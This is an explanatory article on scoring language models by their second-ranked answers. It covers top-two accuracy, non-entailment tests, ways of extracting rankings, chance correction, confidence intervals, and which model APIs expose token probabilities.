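# Scoring a Language Model's Second-Best Answer: Top-Two Accuracy, Non-Entailment Tests and Model Uncertainty

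## What are a model's first and second answers, and what does it mean for a statement to follow?

Researchers often test a language model, a program that predicts text, by giving it multiple-choice questions and counting how often its first choice is correct. When a model answers by ranking the options, some scoring methods also use the order of those it did not pick. The simplest of these methods, top-two accuracy, gives credit when the correct answer is ranked first or second. A separate group of tests measures whether models can tell if a statement follows from a text.

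A model asked which planet in the solar system has the shortest day might spread its probability over four options as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Option | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mercury | 0.15 | 3 |
| B. Jupiter | 0.35 | 2 |
| C. Saturn | 0.45 | 1 |
| D. Earth | 0.05 | 4 |

The correct answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. Saturn takes a little over half an hour longer. Ordinary scoring gives this model 0 for the question, and top-two scoring gives it 1. Both scores lose information, because a model that put 0.97 on Earth would also get 0 under ordinary scoring, and a model that put 0.97 on Jupiter would also get 1 under top-two scoring.

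### From next tokens to a ranking

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

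$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support program has four possible next tokens. It can look up the order (raw score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so looking up the order ranks first and escalating the case ranks second.

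The token that the program prints depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example it picks the second-ranked token about one time in five. In scoring, a model's first answer is the option with the highest probability, even if a particular run prints another.

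Many systems also divide all the raw scores by an adjustable number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, Hydari and Iqbal's top two probabilities become 0.869 and 0.087, and at 2.0 they become 0.453 and 0.255. The order stays the same because every score is divided by the same positive number. Two people who run the same model at different temperatures will therefore find the same second answer, but a different gap between its probability and that of the first.

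The ranking covers the whole vocabulary. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sorts every logit from largest to smallest and studies the shape of the resulting curve. A multiple-choice test needs only a few of those entries. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the prompt lists the options under letters and ends with "Answer:". The tester reads the next-token probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescales them to sum to one. The option with the highest probability is the model's first answer, and the next highest is its second. Letters make this easy because each option is then a single token. Answers that run to several tokens need another method. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, ranks candidates by their average log probability per token.

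### Accuracy, chance and calibration

Single-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct answer first. Top-two accuracy is the share on which it ranks the correct answer first or second, so it is always at least as high as single-answer accuracy for the same rankings.

Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination*, report both measures on a 120-question medical exam. They included top-two accuracy because a physician may use such a system to narrow the options rather than to settle on one. GPT-5 scored 74.0% on single answers and 81.1% on two, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 69.8% and 83.59%. The choice of measure can therefore decide which model comes out ahead. Gemini-3-Pro's top-two lead of two and a half points is only roughly three questions, though,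 which is too small to conclude much from about the two models. The top-two percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 120, so they presumably average several runs or rest on a slightly different count.

There is some evidence that a near miss differs from a complete miss. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the correct answer as a cue. Averaged over 16 models, the cue fixed 65.5% of errors when that token had originally ranked second to fifth, and 30.3% when it had ranked below 1,000th. The 30.3% suggests that some of the improvement in the higher-ranked group also came from the cue giving away part of the answer.

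Any accuracy figure should be reported with its chance level, the score expected from ranking the options at random. With four options and one correct answer, chance is 25% for single-answer accuracy and 50% for top-two accuracy. A score of 55% is therefore 30 percentage points above chance for single-answer accuracy but only 5 points above it for top-two accuracy.

Top-two accuracy belongs to a family of measures, usually written top-*k*, that anyone can apply to any test with ranked answers. The best-known example comes from image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had one official label but might show several objects, so the organisers let a program submit five labels and counted it right if any of them matched. Random guessing would succeed on 0.5% of images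 under that rule, compared with 50% for two guesses among four options. The organisers also found that top-5 and top-1 error ranked the competing systems in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5. The two measures agreed less closely on the endocrinology exam, so the ImageNet result may not hold for other tests.

Both kinds of accuracy depend only on how the model ranks the options. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% probability are correct. Likewise, the 0.35 on Jupiter is well calibrated if about 35% of the options given a similar probability are correct, which nobody can check from one question.

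*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Most of those models had not undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to act as an assistant. Instruction tuning can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured both on a general-knowledge test, using the probabilities of all four options. For Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, instruction tuning and a chat-style prompt together raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.0%, but widened the average gap between probability and frequency from about 4 percentage points to about 24.

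### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference, called recognising textual entailment in older work, is the task of judging whether a statement follows from a text. The text is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. For example, a premise might be "Maria sold her car to her neighbour on Tuesday."

- "Maria's neighbour bought a car" follows from it. The label is entailment.
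- "Nobody bought Maria's car" conflicts with it. The label is contradiction.
- "Maria needed the money" may or may not be true. The label is neutral.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) instructs annotators to label a hypothesis an entailment if it is "definitely true given the premise", a contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the premise does not provide enough information to decide.

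Researchers disagree about how strict "definitely" should be. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes one textbook approach, in which a text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible world where the text is true. Korman, Mack and colleagues argue in *Defining Textual Entailment* that this definition fits ordinary reading badly. Under it, they say, a text that contradicts itself entails everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas, because the text is true in no possible world. The definition also excludes inferences that readers ordinarily make. Anyone told that there are Algerians in Paris will conclude that there are Algerians in France, but Paris might have belonged to another country, so the inference needs a fact about geography that the text does not state.

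Under the most widely cited alternative, from the computer scientist Ido Dagan and colleagues, a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most probably true. *Stress-Testing* calls this "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as reasonable for studying everyday language. Korman and colleagues object that this definition still counts irrelevant statements as entailed. For example, someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now". They propose that a text entails a statement when a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what the statement expresses from what the text expresses.

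The definition of entailment affects which answer counts as correct. "Most of the passengers in the crash survived" suggests that some passengers died, and Korman and colleagues count that as an entailment. An annotator who insists on "definitely true" should mark "some passengers died" as neutral, since the sentence would still hold if everyone had lived. A working definition has to cover both uses, so a text entails a statement if, when the text is true, the statement must be true or readers would ordinarily take it as true. People given the same instructions still choose different labels. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) prints five people's labels for some of its examples. For the statement that two men are smiling and laughing at cats playing on the floor, four chose neutral and one chose entailment.

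### Why non-entailment needs its own score

Many tests use only two labels. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests, merged neutral and contradiction in several older datasets into one class, "not entailment". *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) does the same for Turkish, and tells its annotators that a statement in this class is either plausible but unwarranted or incompatible with the text. In the example above, "Maria needed the money" and "Nobody bought Maria's car" would get the same label, even though the text leaves the first open and rules out the second.

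Scoring a three-label model on a two-label test requires a rule for converting its probabilities. Suppose a model puts 0.40 on entailment, 0.35 on neutral and 0.25 on contradiction. Taking the top label gives entailment, but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first gives 0.60 for non-entailment, which becomes the answer instead. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took the top label for their test, HANS, and found that adding made little difference because the models they tested almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. The choice would matter more for a model with flatter probabilities.

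A high score on entailed statements alone does not show that a model understands the sentences. A program that prints "it follows" for every pair gets 100% on the statements that do follow, 0% on those that do not, and 50% on a test split evenly between them. Less obvious rules can produce the same pattern. McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, consider the rule that a sentence entails any run of words inside it. The rule is right that "John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore", but wrong that "Alice believes Mary is lying" entails "Alice believes Mary". A test made up only of pairs of the first kind could not distinguish a model that uses this rule from one that understands the sentences, and the models of that period did fail badly on pairs of the second kind.

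A program that always rejects the statement can also score well. It would get 65% on one of *GLUE*'s tasks, which is built from sentences with ambiguous pronouns, because 65% of the statements in that test set do not follow. A non-entailment test reports accuracy on the statements that do not follow separately from accuracy on those that do, which reveals whether a program is accepting or rejecting everything.

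Like "top-two", "non-entailment test" can refer to several benchmarks. McCoy and Linzen's set has 88 pairs built around four verbs. HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates to target three specific shortcuts. The Turkish test includes pairs that differ only in a date, a place or a quantity. Accuracy on non-entailment should therefore be reported with the name of the test.

### Where the two subjects meet

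Unlike a single accuracy figure, top-two scoring reflects how a model ranked the possible answers, and non-entailment tests show which kind of item it gets wrong. For example, if half the statements in a test are entailed and half are not, a model that gets 75% of each half right has the same overall score as one that gets every entailed statement right but only half of the others. When a model answers wrongly, it may have ranked the correct label a close second or a distant last.

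Both kinds of detail are available for the same items. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) presented entailment pairs to models as multiple-choice questions with lettered labels and took the most likely letter as the answer. The letters' probabilities rank the labels, as they ranked the planets in the earlier example. They then compared these probabilities with the labels that 100 people had given each pair. They reviewed 40 predictions counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of the 100 people had chosen the model's "incorrect" label. If a model ranks the majority's label second on an item like that, a sizeable minority of people would share its ordering, but it still scores 0 on single-answer accuracy.

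## How is a model's second-ranked answer found?

There are at least six ways to rank a model's answers, including reading the probabilities of the option letters. These methods can give different second-ranked answers for the same model and question, and they require different kinds of access to the model.

| Procedure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Compare option letters | Probabilities for the first token of the reply |
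| Score each option separately | Text replies, one request per option |
| Compare whole-answer probabilities | The probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies |
| Sample many times and count | Text replies from many runs, with random sampling on |
| Beam search | Token probabilities at every step and control over decoding |
| Ask for two answers in words | One text reply |

### When the options are fixed

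Comparing letter probabilities works well if the model replies with a letter straight away. Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and note which option each reply chose. They measured how well the most probable letter matched these readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 on their scale when the two always match. Kappa was 94.1 when the prompt required a fixed format, but 74.7 when it left the format open. In one of their examples, a model's reply begins "A desert environment is characterized by low rainfall" and goes on to choose C, yet the most probable letter is A, probably because the reply opens with the English word "A". A second-ranked answer taken from the same probabilities would be no more reliable.

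A tester can also ask about one option at a time, as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) does. The model receives the question and a single option, then writes a brief analysis and a score from 0 to 100. The option with the second-highest score is the model's second-ranked answer. Because the model gets no list of options, their order cannot affect the result, but the model also cannot compare them. That matters most for options such as "all of the above". On 78 such questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, separate scoring was 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary lettered format.

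The third procedure measures how probable the model finds the text of each option. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *s* is the answer. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score lower. Many testers therefore compare the average probability per token, using the geometric mean. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.30, and another has three tokens with probability 0.60 each. The short option ranks first by product (0.30 to 0.216), but the long option ranks first by average (0.60 to 0.30). Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, remark that averaging has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. A report of second answers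 found this way should at least state which rule the tester used.

### When the model writes its own answer

An open question comes with no list of options, so the tester has to discover the candidates first. The simplest method is to run the model many times with random sampling and count the answers. The second most common answer is the runner-up. (This is different from pass@2, the chance that at least one of two independently sampled answers is correct, since both samples may be the same answer.)

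Small counts make the runner-up unreliable. If two competing answers have probabilities of 25% and 15%, ten samples will separate them by one count on average, but the standard deviation of that gap is about two. Many samples also repeat earlier answers. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. When the answers were short, 30–50% of the samples were repeats. In their example, five samples for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria all give "Canberra", so there is no second answer.

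Fadeeva and colleagues recommend beam search instead. At each step it extends the partial answers it has kept by one token, then keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. It returns distinct answers with their probabilities, and the results do not vary by chance. On the Victoria question, beam search also finds the correct answer, Melbourne. In a second example, about who sang "Thriller", sampling and beam search find the same two answers but rank them in opposite orders. Five samples give Prince three times and Michael Jackson twice, while beam search gives Michael Jackson a probability of 0.39 and Prince 0.34.

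Beam search can still miss an answer. Suppose it keeps two partial answers, and the possible first tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It drops the third token. If each of the first two then splits evenly between two continuations, the best complete answers it finds have probability 0.20 each. If the dropped token always led to the same answer, that answer had probability 0.25 and should have ranked first. The two answers found have a total probability of 0.40, so an unseen answer could have a probability as high as 0.60. If the second answer's probability is larger than the total for all unseen answers, none of them can outrank it.

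Fadeeva and colleagues prove a related result about measuring how much a model's answers disagree. If ten beam-search answers cover more than 84.2% of the total probability, weighting them by their probabilities is guaranteed to give a smaller expected error than using ten random samples. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met that condition, but beam search can do better without meeting it, and in their experiments it usually did.

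Finally, a tester can ask for the best answer and the next best. This works with any chat system, including one that reasons before it replies. However, the model writes its second answer after the first and is influenced by it, so the second may not be the answer that ranked second beforehand. Asking for "another plausible answer" could also produce a different reply from asking for "the second most likely answer". Telling the model that its first answer was wrong changes the question further by adding information.

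### Grouping answers by meaning

Sampling and beam search both rank strings of text, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France.

| Answer | Probability as a string | Probability by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 (with "It's Paris") |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | counted with "Paris" |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |

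If answers are ranked as strings, the top two both mean Paris. If the tester first adds together the probabilities of strings that share a meaning, London ranks second. Beam search can also repeat an answer, as in one example where "Thomas Edison." ranks first and "Edison." second. Top-two credit would then give the model only one distinct guess.

To decide which strings belong together, Kuhn and colleagues used entailment in both directions:

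1. Attach each answer to the question, because "Paris" on its own does not state anything.
2. Give the two question-and-answer texts to a small model trained on natural language inference, which labels the pair.
3. Swap the texts and repeat.
4. Put the answers in the same group only if both labels are entailment.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "In April 1912" entails "in 1912", but the reverse fails because "in 1912" leaves the month open. To save time, the procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. Since the classifier makes some mistakes, the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

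Kuhn and colleagues checked the method against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets. It was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.3% for CoQA, which asks about a given passage. The CoQA figure comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 95.5%. The answers came from OPT, a family of models from 2022, so these figures are not a guide to current performance. Accuracy also depended on the sampling temperature, falling to 61% on 100 hand-checked cases at 1.5, where many answers were nonsense. Mistakes can change which answer ranks second, either by splitting off a paraphrase that then takes second place or by merging a real competitor into another answer.

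Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, combine several of these procedures. They sample answers, group them, and show the model one answer from each group as lettered options, along with "None of the above". The letter probabilities rank the model's own answers. Their grouping rule is looser than two-way entailment, because two answers can share a group if the classifier finds no contradiction in either direction. "In 1912" and "in April 1912" could therefore share a group under this rule but not under two-way entailment.

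They used the letter probabilities to measure confidence in the first answer, and tested how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the score on TriviaQA was 0.940 with grouping and 0.874 without it. All seven models they tested scored lower without grouping, which fits their explanation that paraphrases of the same answer split the probability.

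### Option order

For lettered questions, reordering the options alone can change the ranking. Hanna and Feng asked four models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options, so that on a four-option question each one appeared once in every position. They counted a choice as changed unless the model picked the same option, whatever its letter, in every rotation. The table also gives the share of questions where two or more options tied for first place under separate scoring.

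| Model | Choice changed under rotation | Tie for first place under separate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 26.7% |

The choices were steadier on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, where 6% to 30% changed. Order may not have caused all of these changes, because hosted models can give different replies to identical requests even at temperature zero. All four models are small by current standards, so the rates may well be lower for the strongest systems.

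Hanna and Feng tracked only the first choice. Top-two accuracy does not change if a rotation only swaps the first and second options, but it may change if the rotation brings a third option into the top two.

One remedy is to take a majority vote over the rotations, but this often fails to identify a second answer. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in every rotation on nearly 80% of the MMLU questions, so the vote produces no runner-up on those questions. If the votes split two, one and one, two answers tie for second. Averaging the letter probabilities over the rotations avoids both problems, if the tester can get them.

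### Ties

Ties are common under separate scoring because models tend to give round numbers. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave finer scores and had the fewest ties. Hanna and Feng broke ties with a fixed formula that uses the question's identifier and the tied options, but not their positions on the page. This makes the choice repeatable but unrelated to the model's knowledge.

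The way ties are broken can have a large effect on single-answer accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 59.6% on MMLU if every tie involving the correct answer had been broken against that answer, and 78.3% if every one had been broken in its favor. The effect on top-two accuracy depends on where the tie falls in the ranking, as two invented sets of scores for the earlier planet question show.

| | Saturn | Jupiter (correct) | Mercury | Earth |
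|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie for first | 85 | 85 | 40 | 10 |
| Tie for second | 90 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

In the first row, the tie-breaking rule determines whether Jupiter ranks first or second, so single-answer scoring gives 1 or 0, while top-two scoring gives 1 either way. In the second row, Saturn ranks first under any rule, and the rule determines whether Jupiter or Mercury ranks second. Single-answer scoring therefore gives 0, while top-two scoring gives 0 or 1 depending on the rule. Hanna and Feng's 14.9% for GPT-4.1 mini counts ties for first place, so it does not measure how often top-two credit would be arbitrary. A tester can avoid the arbitrary choice in the second row by giving half credit, which is the average score under random tie-breaking.

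### What current systems let a tester see

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit and use all six procedures. Companies that offer models only through an online interface often withhold the probabilities. OpenAI's interface can return up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position. That is usually enough for four answer letters, although a letter outside the list has no reported probability. The list is less helpful for open answers, since several of the 20 tokens may begin the same answer in different words.

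The setting does not work on every model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models with reasoning turned off. One user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one and gave a server error when asked for the two or more needed to see a runner-up. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

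Users cannot turn off reasoning on some newer models. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting for reasoning effort, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, lists token probabilities among the features removed for GPT-6 Astra.

Google has also restricted access to these probabilities. In 2025 it published a guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, with code for printing the alternatives to each token. J_Kvt, a user of its developer forum, found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. The reply said that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities.

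Claude models can be called with OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one answer per request. A tester can still sample several answers by sending the same question repeatedly. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, so a tester cannot lower the temperature to make their answers more consistent.

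First-token probabilities, where available, describe the model's answer without reasoning. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first raised its MMLU accuracy from 81.8% to 89.1% in Hanna and Feng's study, so a first-token ranking comes from the less accurate way of using the model. Reading the letter probabilities after the reasoning does not solve this, because by then the model has usually named its answer and nearly all the probability goes to that letter, even though another run might reach a different one. Sampling complete runs and counting their conclusions captures that variation, but each sample requires a full run of reasoning.

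## How does credit for two answers change a score?

Once a tester has ranked a model's answers, top-two accuracy has two parts. The first is single-answer accuracy, written $A_1$ below. The second comes from the missed questions, a share of $1 - A_1$, and depends on how often the second-ranked answer to those questions is correct. That rate is second-choice accuracy, $s$. Together they give top-two accuracy, $A_2$:

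$$A_2 = A_1 + (1 - A_1)\,s$$

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and ranks the correct answer second on 10 of the other 40, has $s$ = 25% and $A_2$ = 70%. The formula also works backwards, so a reader can recover second-choice accuracy from two published scores:

$$s = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{1 - A_1}$$

On the endocrinology exam, where Gemini-3-Pro overtook GPT-5 once second answers counted, this gives about 27% for GPT-5 and 46% for Gemini-3-Pro.

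### What a random second choice adds

A model that ranks $n$ options at random gets the first answer right with probability $1/n$. When it misses, the correct answer is one of the $n - 1$ options left, so $s = 1/(n-1)$. Putting both into the formula gives the chance level for top-two accuracy:

$$A_2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} = \frac{2}{n}$$

Testers more often need the chance level for a model whose first choices are good but whose second choices might be no better than random. Suppose $A_1$ is 60% on four-option questions. A random second choice is correct on a third of the misses, so top-two accuracy is 60% + 40%/3, or 73.3%. The extra 13.3 points come from guessing. The gain is larger when there are fewer options.

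| Options | $A_2$ with random ranking | $A_2$ if $A_1$ = 60% and the second choice is random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 64.4% |

When a question has only two options, the correct answer is always in a model's top two, so every model scores 100%. Top-two accuracy is therefore useless on a test where the only answers are "follows" and "does not follow".

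If a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, the baseline for $s$ is the average of $1/(n-1)$ over the missed questions. If the misses are split evenly between four-option and five-option questions, the baseline is about 29%.

A model can also score below this baseline on hard questions, since it may rank two attractive distractors above a correct answer that looks implausible. GPT-5's 27% would be below chance on a four-option exam and just above chance on a five-option one.

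### How two models can change places

Suppose models X and Y take the same test of 200 four-option questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 140 | 130 |
| Correct second answers | 20 of 60 misses | 42 of 70 misses |
| Single-answer accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Second-choice accuracy | 33.3% | 60% |
| Top-two accuracy | 80% | 86% |

X leads Y by five percentage points when only the first answer counts, but trails by six when a correct second answer also earns credit. X's second choices are no better than chance. Y's first answer was wrong on 35% of the questions, and Y had to recover 15 percentage points from those questions to match X, so it needed a second-choice accuracy above 42.9% to overtake.

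A model's $s$ can fall when the model improves, so a high $s$ is not always a good sign. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and ranks the correct answer second on 20 more, which gives an $s$ of 50%. After further training, it ranks the correct answer first on 15 of those 20 questions, and nothing else changes. Single-answer accuracy rises to 75% and top-two accuracy stays at 80%, but $s$ falls to 20%, because those 15 questions no longer count as misses and only 5 of the remaining 25 misses have the correct answer second.

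For the same reason, the values of $s$ for two models come from different questions. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both models missed, though there may be few of them.

### Correcting for chance

A common correction rescales a score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If $c$ is the chance level, the corrected score is

$$\frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

For four options, $c$ is 0.25 for single-answer accuracy and 0.5 for top-two accuracy. A single-answer accuracy of 60% becomes 0.35/0.75, or 46.7%. If the same model picks its second answers at random, its top-two accuracy is 73.3%, which becomes 0.233/0.5, also 46.7%.

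If the second choice is random, corrected top-two accuracy equals corrected single-answer accuracy for any number of options $n$ above two. The share of questions missed on both guesses is then $(1 - A_1)(n-2)/(n-1)$, where $A_1$ is the uncorrected single-answer accuracy. The correction divides this share by $1 - 2/n$, which gives $(1 - A_1)\,n/(n-1)$. The corrected single-answer score falls short of 1 by the same amount. If corrected top-two accuracy is higher than corrected single-answer accuracy, the second choices did better than chance.

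Model X's corrected score is 60% with either one answer or two. Model Y's rises from 53.3% with one answer to 72% with two. A tester can also correct $s$ directly, using a chance level of $1/(n-1)$. This gives 0% for X and 40% for Y.

The correction assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge would be equally likely to choose any of the distractors. If one distractor is absurd, a model can discard it and guess among the remaining options. On a four-option question, if its first choice was wrong, its second would be right half the time rather than a third of the time.

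### How certain is second-choice accuracy?

Second-choice accuracy rests only on the missed questions, so its error bar is wider than the size of the test suggests. If a model misses $m$ questions, the usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}$$

If we treat the published endocrinology exam figures as one run of 120 questions, GPT-5 missed about 31 and Gemini-3-Pro about 36. The 95% error bar on each model's $s$ is then about 16 points either way. Gemini-3-Pro's $s$ is 18 points higher, but the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +41, so we can't conclude from this exam that its second choices are better.

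This simple formula breaks down for small samples. If a model misses four questions and its second answer is correct on all four, the formula gives an error of zero. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, warn about this problem in small evaluations generally, where such intervals can shrink to nothing or extend past 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both faults:

$$\frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

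Here $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A score of four out of four gives an interval from 51% to 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, uses the same kind of interval for scores at or near 100%.

The Wilson interval for $s$ is 23% to 46% for model X, which has 60 misses, and 48% to 71% for model Y, which has 70. These are just enough misses to distinguish the two models. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions misses only four, and if its second answer is correct on two of them, the interval is 15% to 85%. A useful estimate of $s$ for such a model requires a harder test or a much longer one.

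A tester comparing two models' top-two accuracy on the same questions should look at the questions where only one model gets credit, because questions where both succeed or both fail do not affect the difference between the scores.

### Half credit, reciprocal rank and hits at k

Top-two accuracy treats a correct second answer as fully equal to a correct first answer. Other measures give it less credit.

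Half credit gives 1 point when the correct answer ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks second, so the overall score is $A_1 + (A_2 - A_1)/2$, the average of the two accuracies. Reciprocal rank gives 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so third place earns a third of a point. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank.

Hits at $k$, also written Hits@*k*, is the share of questions on which the correct answer ranks among the first $k$:

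$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct answer to question $i$. The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Hits at 1 is single-answer accuracy, and hits at 2 is top-two accuracy. ImageNet's top-five error is one minus hits at 5. Early tests of the facts stored in language models used the name "precision at $k$" for hits at $k$. For search engines, that name usually means the share of the first $k$ results that are relevant, which cannot exceed $1/k$ for a question with one correct answer.

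The order of models X and Y depends on the measure. The table's reciprocal rank values are based on the assumption that the correct answer is third for half of each model's remaining questions and fourth for the other half.

| Measure | Credit for ranks 1 to 4 | Chance | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Half credit | 1, ½, 0, 0 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
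| Mean reciprocal rank | 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ | 52.1% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Top-two accuracy | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |

Y scores slightly higher than X on half credit but slightly lower on reciprocal rank. Both measures give half a point for second place, but reciprocal rank also gives partial credit when the correct answer comes third or last, which happens more often with X. Giving this extra credit is odd on short lists of options, since a model that ranked every correct answer last of four would still score 25%. Reciprocal rank makes more sense for long lists, where tenth place out of thousands is a good result.

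The ranking may also change from run to run, for example when a model reasons before scoring the options. Hariri and colleagues give a method for handling this that works with any scheme of partial credit. The tester counts how often each outcome occurs, adds one to every count, and averages the credits, weighting each by its outcome's share of the new total. Adding one to each count amounts to assuming beforehand that every split among the outcomes is equally likely.

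Suppose that in five runs of one question, the correct answer ranks first twice, second twice and lower once. The adjusted counts are 3, 3 and 2, out of 8. With half credit for second place, the score is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/8, or 0.56, compared with a plain average of 0.60. The method also gives a standard deviation, here 0.13, without simulation. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the model's behaviour on a fixed set of questions, not uncertainty from the choice of questions.

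### Two ranked answers and two samples

Pass@2 also involves two answers, but the tester draws them independently at random. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

$$\text{pass@2} = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

Top-two credit depends on the rank of the correct answer and pass@2 on its probability, so the two can differ in either direction.

| Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Top-two credit | Pass@2 |
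|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the correct answer always ranks second, so it earns top-two credit. Two samples are both the wrong answer 49% of the time, in which case the second sample adds nothing. In the second row, the correct answer ranks third and earns nothing under top-two scoring, but about a third of pairs of samples include it.

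When each answer is a single token, changing the temperature affects pass@2 but not top-two credit. For the first row, pass@2 rises from 0.51 to 0.63 at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.29 at a temperature of 0.5. Reports of a pass@2 score should therefore include the sampling settings.

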